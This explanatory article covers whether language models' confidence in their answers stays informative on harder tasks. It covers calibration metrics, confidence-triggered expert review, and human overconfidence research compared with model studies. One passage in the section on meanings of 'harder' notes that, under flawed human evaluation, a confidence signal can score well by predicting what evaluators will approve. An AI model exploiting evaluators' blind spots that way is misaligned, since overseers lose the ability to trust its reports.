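# Whether a model's confidence in its own answers stays informative on tasks harder than its training data

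## Confidence, calibration and error discrimination

A language model can give each of its answers a confidence, which is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. Confidence has good calibration when it matches how often the model is right, so that 80% of answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. It has good error discrimination when correct answers tend to receive higher confidence than incorrect ones, whatever the exact values are.

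Models produce more output than experts can check, and much of the interest in a model's confidence comes from its use as an easy way to choose which outputs experts see. This works only if confidence stays informative on the tasks where people most want help, which are often harder than the tasks developers used to train and test the model.

Cancer researchers who assemble patient groups need to know which line of therapy each patient is on, and clinicians traditionally determine this by reading the whole treatment history. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, make the decision at every change of drugs for 136 patients whose histories clinicians had already judged. The model also rated, from 0 to 10, how likely a clinician was to agree. The team then simulated reviewing the patients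 in different orders, and measured how many clinicians had to review before the remaining patients with a wrong call fell to 5% of the group. Clinicians had to review 81.9% of patients in random order, 62.2% when they started with the model's least confident cases, 44.6% when they used a score built from clinicians' earlier corrections of similar calls, and 29.8% when an oracle picked only patients with errors. Stated confidence therefore reduced the work, but clinicians still reviewed about twice as many patients as they would have with perfect knowledge of the errors.

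### Four sources of confidence

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to have the model state it, which is called verbalised confidence. The model is given a question, usually together with its answer, and writes a number or phrase expressing its confidence. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses a prompt that requests a score from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain), then divides the score by 100. This method works with any model that accepts text, including one that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface.

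Token probability uses numbers that the model computes anyway. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or piece of a word. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed models a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true, and took the probability of "True" as the confidence, which they called P(True). Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, use a similar check with "Yes" and "No", and divide out the probability that falls on other words:

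$$c = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

Sampling agreement is the share of a model's answers that match the most common one when it answers the same question several times with some randomness. If seven out of ten answers match, the score is 0.7. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes several times as much computation as answering once, and a model that makes the same mistake all ten times scores 1.

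A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, and outputs a probability that the answer is correct. Fitting the probe requires questions with known outcomes and access to the model's weights. Running it afterwards takes little compute. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* that theirs takes less than generating a single token.

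There is good evidence, at least for small models, that these signals do not all measure the same underlying quantity, though researchers often treat them as interchangeable. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared three of the four in five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Raw verbalised confidence was almost uncorrelated with the other two signals (a pooled rank correlation of 0.086). It was also inconsistent across formats. The team asked for confidence as a number, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing, and the correlations between these formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. In the third format, a correct answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds two thirds.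 Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the answers they had rated 90 or more out of 100.

Yang and colleagues found that verbalised confidence was the best or second-best signal on all seven of their datasets for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, but did not consistently beat random numbers for Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B. Results about verbalised confidence are therefore specific to the model and to how it was asked.

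### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model gives N answers. Let c_i be its confidence in answer i, and let z_i be 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_i$$

A model with a mean confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.6 has an overconfidence of 0.3. But errors in opposite directions can cancel in this average. If a model gives half its answers with a confidence of 0.9 and half with 0.5, and 70% are correct in each half, its overconfidence is zero even though both confidence levels are off by 0.2.

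Expected calibration error (ECE) removes the cancellation between groups. It sorts answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers n_b in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

In the example above, the ECE is 0.2. ECE depends somewhat on how the analyst draws the bins. For verbalised confidence, Ghosh and colleagues got 0.037 with fifteen bins and 0.033 with ten, so small differences between published figures mean little.

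The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - z_i)^2$$

The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination. When answers are grouped into suitable confidence bins, the score equals a calibration term (reliability), minus a term for how far accuracy differs between high-confidence and low-confidence answers (resolution), plus accuracy × (1 − accuracy). The last term depends only on how often the model is right, and rises from 0.0475 at 95% accuracy to 0.25 at 50%. A Brier score can therefore get worse on harder questions because the model fails more often, even if the other two terms don't change.

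Error discrimination has its own measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random, and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is the share of such bets that win, and a tie counts as half a win:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{correct}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{correct}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

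A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means every correct answer has higher confidence than every incorrect one. The value depends only on the order of the confidences.

### Why good calibration is not enough

If a model gives a confidence of 0.7 to each of 100 answers and 70 of them are correct, its confidence equals its accuracy, so the ECE is zero. The AUROC is 0.5 because all 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer are ties. An expert with time to check only 30 answers has to pick them at random and will find nine of the 30 errors on average.

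In the second case, the model assigns a confidence of 0.99 to the 70 correct answers and 0.95 to the 30 wrong ones. The model is badly overconfident, but the expert who reviews the 30 answers with the lowest confidence finds every error. The figures below are calculated from these two invented cases, using ten equal-width bins for the ECE.

| Confidence | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Errors found in 30 reviews |
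|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.5 | 9 on average |
| 0.99 if correct, 0.95 if wrong | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.271 | 1 | 30 |

On both ECE and Brier score the signal that is useless for review comes out ahead.

Real models can come close to giving a constant confidence score. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled stated confidence from three models on mathematics problems. Whether the answers were right or wrong, the scores clustered on a few high values, with fewer than 5% below 0.5. Ghosh and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern when they compared confidence signals on the same 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. After rescaling, verbalised confidence had about half the ECE of sampling agreement (0.033 against 0.068) and half the resolution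 (0.032 against 0.064). It looked well calibrated because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy. In this case the Brier score favoured sampling agreement, the more useful signal (0.147 against 0.171 for verbalised confidence).

Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor error discrimination. An analyst who has checked a sample of answers can fit a rule that maps each stated confidence to the accuracy observed at that level. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), such a rule cut the ECE of verbalised confidence in four models from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032. The AUROC was 0.53–0.60 before the rule was applied, and no rule of this kind can improve it much, because a rule that preserves the order of the scores cannot move a wrong answer below a right one. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) applies this to review, concluding that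 if a score does not distinguish costly errors from sound answers, neither a new threshold nor another rescaling will recover the distinction.

A confidence signal that ranks answers well but is poorly calibrated is more promising than one with the opposite fault. Xie and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.775 and an ECE of 0.411 for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on trivia questions. Its confidence scores rank its answers decently but are far too extreme. Recalibrating the scores on a sample of checked answers can largely correct this.

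Discrimination determines how many errors experts find per hour of review, but calibration still matters for estimating how many errors remain among the answers nobody checked. If confidence c is calibrated, the sum of 1 − c over those answers is a trustworthy estimate. Oni and colleagues use it to decide when clinicians can stop reviewing.

### Confidence in an answer and confidence in an ability

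Most models produce different answers when they face the same question twice, so "how sure is the model?" has two readings. Response confidence concerns one particular answer. Capability confidence concerns the model's chance of solving the question at all, averaged over the answers it might have given. Yang and colleagues define the target of capability confidence for a question x as

$$\mu(x) = P(\text{a randomly sampled answer to } x \text{ is correct})$$

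and estimate it by sampling 100 answers per question.

If a model answers a question correctly six times in ten, its ideal capability confidence is 0.6 for every answer, while its ideal response confidence is 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each incorrect one. Yang and colleagues prove that for any confidence that depends only on the question, the expected Brier score against single answers equals the Brier score against μ, the model's probability of answering correctly, plus the variance of correctness. Here that variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so even a perfect capability estimate gets a mediocre expected score of 0.24 when graded against individual answers.

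An expert reviewing outputs needs response confidence, because the expert is judging a specific answer. Capability confidence is better suited to deciding in advance which questions to give the model. The signals do not all fit neatly into one of these two categories. A probe that uses only the question cannot distinguish right answers to that question from wrong ones, while P(True) in its original form evaluates the answer itself. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question before seeing any answer, a quantity they call P(IK), for "I know". After training only on trivia, P(IK) still helped to separate the arithmetic, code and story-completion questions that the model could answer from those it could not, but it was poorly calibrated on these new tasks.

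### The review trigger

Confidence-triggered review sends an output to an expert only when confidence falls below a threshold. The threshold has to come from somewhere. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, give a procedure for AI judges that compare two texts, and it carries over to other tasks:

1. Collect cases like those the system will face, have people judge them, and record the model's answer and confidence for each.
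2. Choose a tolerable error rate for the answers that nobody will review, say 10%.
3. Start from a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and lower it in steps. At each step compute the error rate among the checked answers at or above the threshold, and a statistical upper bound on that rate. Keep the last threshold before the bound exceeds the tolerable rate.
4. On new cases, accept every answer at or above the threshold and escalate the rest.

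The upper bound is needed because a handful of high-confidence answers may all be right by chance. Jung and colleagues tested the procedure on judgements of summaries, with 500 checked cases and a target of 90% agreement with people, over 1,000 random splits of the data. Setting the threshold at 0.9, on the assumption that confidence was calibrated, reached the target in 42.0% of splits. The full procedure, which passed hard cases up a chain of three models, reached it in 90.8%, and the models settled 55.7% of the comparisons without human help. The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the checked ones, which may not hold when the tasks become harder.

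A small experiment in *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) shows how many errors an expert would catch by reviewing only a model's least confident answers. The model answered 100 questions and got 62 right. A simple statistical model then scored each answer from seven easily computed signals, including the agreement among sampled answers, and achieved an AUROC of 0.833. The 50 most confident answers contained 47 correct ones, so an expert who reviewed the other 50 would see 35 of the 38 errors. The remaining three are confident errors, wrong answers that score above the threshold and reach users unreviewed. If the expert had time for only 25 reviews, they would see 16 errors and miss the 22 among the top 75 answers.

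Confidence thresholds do not transfer between models. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) compared models that assigned codes to qualitative research data. GPT-4o never stated a confidence above 0.9, so a threshold just above that value would have sent all its work to human review. Gemini Flash gave over 91% of its annotations a confidence of 0.7 or higher, and below 0.9 its confidence carried almost no information. For some tasks there may be no useful threshold. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, asked a recent OpenAI model to predict the rolls of weighted three-sided dice from short descriptions. When the description contained no information about the weighting, the model's stated confidence averaged 90.9 out of 100. When it contained a weak hint, confidence averaged 0.4, though the predictions were about equally bad. Escalating the least confident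 predictions did no better than escalating predictions at random. Predicting dice is an unusual task, and the study tested one model with one prompt design. Still, the result is a good reason to test a confidence score on a task before relying on it there.

An accurate estimate of risk is not enough to decide which answers an expert should review. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) ranked 720 answers, half of them wrong, for a reviewer with time to check a fifth of them. They compared ranking by risk alone with ranking by risk, severity and ease of repair. Both rankings left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed, which is close to the minimum possible. After repairs, 88% of the wrong answers remained under the risk-only ranking, compared with 72% under the combined ranking. The errors were synthetic and the researchers wrote the repair rules themselves, so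 the size of the gap may not carry over to real work. Lail similarly argues that when experts disagree on a question, the model's uncertainty may be entirely appropriate, and another expert label will not remove it.

### Three meanings of "harder"

A task can be harder than a model's training data because the model succeeds less often, because the questions come from another domain, or because evaluators cannot check the answers. Confidence could stay informative under one of these changes but not another, so evidence about one does not establish what happens under the others.

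Success rate is the easiest of the three to measure. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the results of thousands of language models, with a method from educational testing. It gives each model j an ability θ_j and each question i a difficulty β_i, and fits them so that

$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}$$

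A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. These difficulties mostly correlated only weakly with human indicators such as school grade or expert rating. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 in one mathematics dataset and at −0.08 in another. Sorting questions by how hard people find them may therefore be a poor way to test how a model's confidence responds to questions that are hard for the model.

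A confidence signal fitted to one domain can fail in another even when the model's success rate stays the same. Yang and colleagues trained a probe for Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics. Its Brier score, measured against the model's expected accuracy, was 0.048 on problems of the same kind and 0.083 on harder problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, it was 0.830, worse than the 0.311 for random numbers. The probe's score therefore worsened far more with the move to factual questions than with the move to harder mathematics. The Brier score does not separate lost calibration, which a few checked answers might repair, from lost discrimination.

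Confidence is also harder to evaluate when people cannot reliably check the answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is judging from a set of safety experiments how an advanced AI system will behave once deployed. These are not necessarily the tasks on which models fail most often, and a competition problem that defeats nearly every model may take seconds to mark. But calculating ECE, the Brier score or AUROC requires knowing which answers were correct, as does setting a review threshold. If evaluators' judgements of correctness are wrong in a consistent direction, a confidence signal can score well on all three measures by predicting what the evaluators will approve.

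## Human overconfidence on hard questions, and the comparison with machines

Psychologists have repeatedly found that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Some attribute it to a flaw in human reasoning, and others to the statistics of noisy judgement. If the statistical explanation is right, a model could show the same effect without having the human flaw.

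### The evidence from people

Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published the classic demonstration of human overconfidence on hard questions in 1977. An earlier review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, describes the same experiments. Participants chose between two answers, then gave the probability that their choice was correct, from 0.5 (a guess) to 1 (certainty).

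Two of the tasks were designed to be extremely difficult. Participants judged whether European or Asian children had drawn small sketches, and whether a stock would be up or down three weeks after the end of a price chart. They answered correctly for 53% of the drawings and 47% of the stocks. Their average confidence was 68% on the drawings and 65% on the stocks, according to Plous's *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. Lichtenstein and colleagues found no evidence of calibration on either task, though people answering at chance level have little knowledge for their confidence to reflect.

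A little knowledge improved both accuracy and calibration. Two other groups studied ten samples of handwriting, then judged whether a European or an American had written each of ten more. The group whose study samples were labeled got 71% right and was much better calibrated than the group without labels, which got 51% right.

On general knowledge questions, the researchers divided 50 graduate students into stronger and weaker participants, and the questions into easy and hard. The weaker participants were substantially overconfident on the hard questions, and the stronger ones were substantially underconfident on the easy questions. Weaker participants were close to calibrated on the easy questions, with 85% correct and a mean confidence of 0.82, as were stronger participants on the hard ones, with 69% correct and a mean of 0.71. New groups who took only a hard test or only an easy one showed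 almost the same pattern, so mixing the two kinds of question did not cause it. Special expertise did not improve calibration when accuracy was equal. Psychology students got 76% right on both psychology and general knowledge, and their calibration was the same on both.

Across 16 experiments, mean confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91, so people were generally less confident when the questions were harder. But their confidence varied much less than their accuracy: mean confidence ranged from 0.65 to 0.86, while accuracy ranged from 0.43 to 0.92.

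### Why overconfidence grows as accuracy falls

A simple formula describes confidence that responds to difficulty too weakly. Let a be accuracy on a set of questions, m an average level, and k the share of any change in accuracy that shows up in confidence:

$$c = m + k(a - m)$$

Subtracting a from both sides gives overconfidence:

$$c - a = (1 - k)(m - a)$$

When k is below 1, confidence is too high wherever accuracy is below m and too low wherever it is above. For example, if m = 0.7 and k = 0.4, an accuracy of 0.9 yields a confidence of 0.78, which is 0.12 too low, and an accuracy of 0.3 yields 0.54, which is 0.24 too high. The ranges in the 16 experiments suggest a similar k of about 0.43 (0.21 divided by 0.49).

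A k below 1 need not mean that anyone is reasoning badly. Suppose a person's sense of their own accuracy on a set of questions is s = a + e, where e is random error, and they know from experience that their average accuracy is m. If a and e are independent and roughly normally distributed, with variances σ_a² and σ_e², the best estimate of a is

$$m + k(s - m), \qquad k = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

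Averaging over the error at a given a gives the first formula. A k of 0.4 means that the error has 1.5 times the variance of the accuracy being estimated. Someone who reports this estimate is calibrated over the usual mix of questions but overconfident on any subset that is harder than average.

If the mix of questions then changes, the person is no longer well calibrated, even though they use the same rule as before. In the illustration, when average accuracy falls from 0.7 to 0.4, mean confidence falls only to 0.58, so overall overconfidence rises from zero to 0.18.

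This kind of miscalibration is fairly harmless for review. As long as k is above zero, confidence still ranks sets of questions in the right order, and anyone who knows m and k can recover accuracy as m + (c − m)/k. However, the correction multiplies any error in c by 1/k, which is 2.5 here. The formula also describes averages over sets, so it doesn't show whether the right answers within a set get higher confidence than the wrong ones.

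### How much of the effect is an artefact

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu showed in 1994 that people whose private judgements are perfectly calibrated can still look miscalibrated if the confidence they report contains random error. For example, a person might feel 60% sure on 100 hard questions and be right 60% of the time, and feel 90% sure on 100 easy questions and be right 90% of the time. If they report the other number by mistake on a random fifth of each set, their mean reported confidence is 66% on the hard questions and 84% on the easy ones, which is a hard-easy effect with k = 0.6. When the same answers are grouped by reported confidence, those reported at 90% are right only 84% of the time, and those reported at 60% are right 66% of the time.

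Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, separate several ways in which such a pattern can arise. One is the scale-end effect, which explains the example above. On a scale from 0.5 to 1, errors near either end can only push a report inwards. Another is linear dependency, which comes from the analysis. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so plotting it against accuracy uses the same measurement twice. If two people both have a true accuracy and a confidence of 0.75, but by luck one scores 0.70 and the other 0.80, the lower scorer looks overconfident and the higher scorer underconfident. A third is regression to the mean. When two quantities are imperfectly correlated, extreme values of one tend to go with less extreme values of the other.

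The team then reviewed 130 sets of results from two-choice general knowledge tests. In 35 of them, the experimenters had drawn questions at random from a defined population, such as all the countries of the world. In the other 95, they had picked the questions another way or had not said how. Mean confidence was 0.73 in both groups. Accuracy was 0.72 on the randomly drawn questions and 0.64 on the others, so overconfidence was 0.01 and 0.09. Part of this gap remained at equal difficulty. Among sets with an accuracy of about 0.65, overconfidence was 0.05 for randomly drawn questions and 0.10 for the others.

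The likely reason is that quiz writers favour surprising facts, where a normally reliable clue points to the wrong answer. Lichtenstein and colleagues had themselves warned about this, giving the example of whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. The same caution applies to AI benchmarks whose makers keep the questions that models get wrong.

Juslin and colleagues also fitted lines relating overconfidence to accuracy. In the formula, the slope of each line is −(1 − k), so it implies a value of k.

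| Question sets | Slope | Implied k |
|---|---|---|
| Selected (95 sets) | −0.72 | 0.28 |
| Representative (35 sets) | −0.53 | 0.47 |
| Representative, from the team's own laboratory (17 sets) | −0.63 | 0.37 |
| The same 17, corrected for scale-end effects | −0.41 | 0.59 |
| The same 17, corrected for linear dependency | −0.42 | 0.58 |
| The same 17, corrected for both | −0.20 | 0.80 |

To correct for linear dependency, the team measured accuracy on one half of the questions and overconfidence on the other half. After both corrections, the slope was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, but its margin of error was ±0.27, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a substantial one. The researchers advise caution because each correction makes its own assumptions. Harvey (1997) had earlier objected that proponents of the regression argument use "overconfidence"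 to mean something other than what cognitive psychologists set out to explain.

Only some of the artefacts matter to someone deciding which answers to review. Random error in reported confidence matters because the reviewer sees the reported number, and the error misleads them whether or not a psychologist would call it a bias. Luck in measuring accuracy has no bearing on new questions.

### Does lack of skill hide itself?

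Kruger and Dunning (1999) argue in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* that producing a right answer and recognising one often take the same skill. Someone who cannot write grammatically, for example, will also struggle to spot grammatical errors. People who lack a skill would therefore be unable to notice that they lack it, and would overestimate themselves most.

In their first study, 65 undergraduates rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers scored them on how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. The students then estimated how their ability to recognise what is funny ranked among their peers. On average they put themselves at the 66th percentile, when the average is the 50th by definition. The bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile and put themselves at the 58th, while the top quarter underestimated their rank. Further studies tested logical reasoning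 and English grammar. Across the three kinds of test, students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average and thought they were at the 62nd.

Kruger and Dunning also tested the proposed cause. They measured error discrimination by asking participants which of their own answers were right, and reported that poor discrimination helped to explain the inflated estimates. After training in logic, the low scorers became better at recognising how badly they had done.

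Kruger and Dunning anticipated the objection that regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. They replied that regression alone should make the top quarter's error about as large as the bottom quarter's, and it was much smaller. Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, account for this difference by combining regression with a general tendency to rate oneself above average. In the joke study, if everyone's estimate follows the line 66 + k(true percentile − 50), the bottom quarter's figures imply a k of about 0.21. The same line gives the top quarter, at roughly the 88th percentile, an estimate of 74. The errors are then 46 points at the bottom and 14 at the top, with no difference in insight between the two groups. In Krueger and Mueller's replication, none of the variables they tried as a stand-in for insight explained the errors, and the asymmetry disappeared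 once they removed either regression or the above-average tendency.

In *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (The Psychologist), Robert McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala call the usual analysis of the effect "double dipping" because it uses the same test score both to rank people and to determine whether they overestimated themselves. Juslin and colleagues described the same problem, which they called linear dependency, in another setting.

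Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) used a test that avoids the quartile comparison. If low ability keeps people from recognizing it, people with low ability should misjudge themselves by more. They found instead that the size of the misjudgement was equal across the range of measured intelligence. Participants had rated themselves by marking one of 25 columns from very low to very high, and the researchers converted the columns to IQ points in equal steps. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, argues that this conversion probably produced the result, because IQ scores follow a normal distribution and a normal scale would have been more suitable. A reply to McIntosh and Della Sala in The Psychologist cites similar findings among medical residents, gun owners and chess players. These findings show that the pattern is common, which few of the critics deny, but do much less to settle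 its cause.

Two further findings limit what the Dunning-Kruger results show about confidence in an answer. First, percentile estimates concern how people compare with others, and these can fall as confidence in their own score rises. Moore and Healy report that on hard tasks people overestimate their own score yet believe they did worse than others. Second, greater skill doesn't reliably make people better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment were less overconfident than non-experts, but their confidence was about as poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, and they were at least as confident when wrong.

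### Tests on language models

The analogy with people covers two comparisons that researchers can easily confuse. The first compares models on the same questions, to test whether weaker models are more overconfident. The second compares questions, to test whether a given model is more overconfident where it is less accurate. Only the second bears directly on a review threshold, because a threshold sorts the answers of a single model.

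*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) makes both comparisons, using multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages and six language models. Each model gave a confidence from 0 to 1 with each answer. For every pair of questions, it also picked the one it was more confident about, and the researchers turned these choices into scores with rating systems like those used to rank chess players.

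Weaker models such as Mistral and Phi-3 overestimated their accuracy, while GPT-4o's estimates were closer to its actual accuracy. Models were also more overconfident in programming languages where their accuracy was low, such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon, and were better calibrated or even underconfident in Python and JavaScript.

The plotted results resemble the human pattern, but the statistics behind them are weak. The paper defines overconfidence as confidence minus accuracy, yet its main correlations use stated confidence minus the score from pairwise choices. These correlations are positive (0.775), so what the paper calls overestimation rises with performance, the reverse of a Dunning-Kruger effect. The rows for models and languages are identical, including the p-value, which is consistent with 37 data points and could not come from six models. The researchers also rescaled the pairwise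 scores to run from 0 to 1, so their absolute level means little, and the rescaling may explain why strong models appear underconfident by this measure.

The shrinkage formula is enough to explain the pattern in the plot of stated confidence against accuracy. A model that gave a confidence of 0.85 for every language would have a k of zero, and its overconfidence would rise by the same amount as its accuracy fell.

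*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence, because people and models answered questions from the same pool. An algorithm generated yes-or-no reasoning problems that were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Five models answered them, from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o1, all now well behind the current generation. Participants recruited online each answered ten questions from a subset of 2,000.

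People got 66% right and estimated 70%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as people, and o1 was slightly more accurate, but all five models were far more overconfident than people, overestimating their accuracy by between 20% (o1) and 60% (GPT-3.5). Average confidence was very similar across the models despite large differences in accuracy, so k was close to zero between models.

Within each model, however, confidence and accuracy were strongly related. When GPT-4o or o1 was 10 percentage points less confident, it was about 25 points less accurate. For the same drop in confidence, Llama 3.1 was about 15 points less accurate, and people about 5. Sun and colleagues read the steep slope as a strong Dunning-Kruger effect, since the models' overconfidence grew quickly as they became less sure. People's overconfidence shrank as they became less sure. They were right 81% of the time when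 certain, and 54% of the time when they put their chances at 50%.

The slope also has a more favourable interpretation. If confidence followed the shrinkage formula exactly, accuracy would change by 1/k for each unit of confidence, so a slope of 2.5 corresponds to k = 0.4. A small drop in such a model's confidence would indicate a larger drop in accuracy, and a confidence threshold set using checked answers could help flag likely errors. But the useful variation falls within a narrow band. When Sun and colleagues later sorted model answers by confidence, their "low" group ran from 80% to 90%.

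A model's stated confidence can mislead people who see it without context. In one experiment, participants answered a question, saw a model's answer, and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but they also became more overconfident. Overconfidence rose by 4.2 points when they saw only the model's answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw its confidence, although seeing the confidence did not significantly improve accuracy further.

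### Which human explanations could apply to a model

Some explanations attribute human overconfidence to motives, such as the wish to think well of oneself. A language model has no obvious counterpart to this, although training could have a similar effect if it rewards confident answers. Motive does not fully explain human overconfidence, however. Plous describes an experiment in which 39 of 42 participants agreed to bet on answers they had rated at odds of 50 to 1 or better, and they seem to have believed those odds, since the terms of the bet would have cost them money overall.

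Noise is a better candidate explanation. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that varies difficulty while keeping the type of question fixed (*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 2026). They consider regression to the mean the most parsimonious account of the hard-easy effect, and expect the effect in any system whose confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. However, random error in reporting, as in the account of Erev and colleagues, makes accuracy change less than confidence does, which fits the human slope of 0.5 but not the models' 2.5. Sun and colleagues also found little random error that could explain the effect, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o gave nearly identical answers and confidence when run five more times. The remaining possibility is that a model has poor evidence about how hard a question is and misjudges it the same way each time. Its confidence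 would then stay near the level that suited more familiar questions, as in the derivation of k above.

Missing skill is the hardest explanation to assess. Sun and colleagues suggest that a person who sees the name of a Roman emperor may realise that they know little Roman history, while a model has no mechanism for detecting gaps in its training data. This claim is probably too strong, since Kadavath and colleagues' models could partly predict which questions they would get right, even on new kinds of task. A better test would be to train models in different ways and measure whether the ability to solve problems and the ability to judge solutions improve together. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* proposes this test but does not carry it out.

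The two explanations differ in how much recalibration can help. If weak evidence about difficulty only compresses a model's confidence, recalibrating on the harder task can largely fix the problem. If the model lacks the skill to recognise its own mistakes, it loses the ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which recalibration cannot restore.

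## How language models' confidence changes as questions get harder

Language models usually state lower confidence on harder questions, but their confidence tends to fall less than their accuracy. The difference varies widely between models and tasks. In the shrinkage formula, k is the share of a change in accuracy that shows up in confidence. Recent experiments imply values of k from almost zero to above 0.9.

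### LifeEval

Easy and hard questions often differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so it can be difficult to tell why a model's confidence changed. Michael and colleagues designed the LifeEval question set to vary difficulty alone. They used it and five other question sets to study eleven models from 2024 and 2025, and they preregistered their analysis plan.

A LifeEval question works as follows:

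1. The prompt gives an American's sex, an age the person has already reached, and a margin of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.
2. The model guesses the age at which the person will die.
3. The model states the probability that its guess is within the margin.
4. The researchers calculate the true probability from US Social Security life tables.

For a guess g and a margin r, the true probability is

$$p = \sum_{i=g-r}^{g+r} S_i\, q_i$$

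where S_i is the chance that the person survives to age i, and q_i is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. The difficulty of a question is 1 minus the probability that the best possible guess would achieve. Since the tables give an exact probability for every guess, luck in the scoring cannot create a hard-easy effect, as it could in many studies of people.

At the 1-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. At the 20-year margin they were underconfident, averaging 80.5% when the true probability was 92.0%. Between the two margins, confidence rose by 46 points while the true probability rose by 82, which implies a k of about 0.56.

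This average combines two groups of models that differ greatly. Michael and colleagues measured how steeply overconfidence rose with difficulty. The average slope was 0.168 for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.732 for the others, called chat models in the study. Nearly all the models made guesses close to the best possible, so when difficulty rose by 10 points, accuracy fell by about 10 points. With these slopes, confidence fell by about 8 points for reasoning models and by fewer than 3 for chat models. Reasoning models' confidence also correlated more strongly with the true probability (0.94 against 0.48), so it ranked questions by difficulty more accurately.

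| Model | Type | Slope | Mean confidence | Mean true probability | Responses with strong signs of recalled table values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.053 | 57.2% | 54.4% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 0.092 | 53.4% | 53.8% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 0.180 | 53.1% | 54.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-o3 | Reasoning | 0.189 | 54.1% | 54.2% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 0.192 | 63.6% | 53.8% | 34.9% |
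| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 0.327 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 0.604 | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 0.782 | 63.7% | 53.3% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 0.874 | 72.0% | 53.5% | 7.5% |
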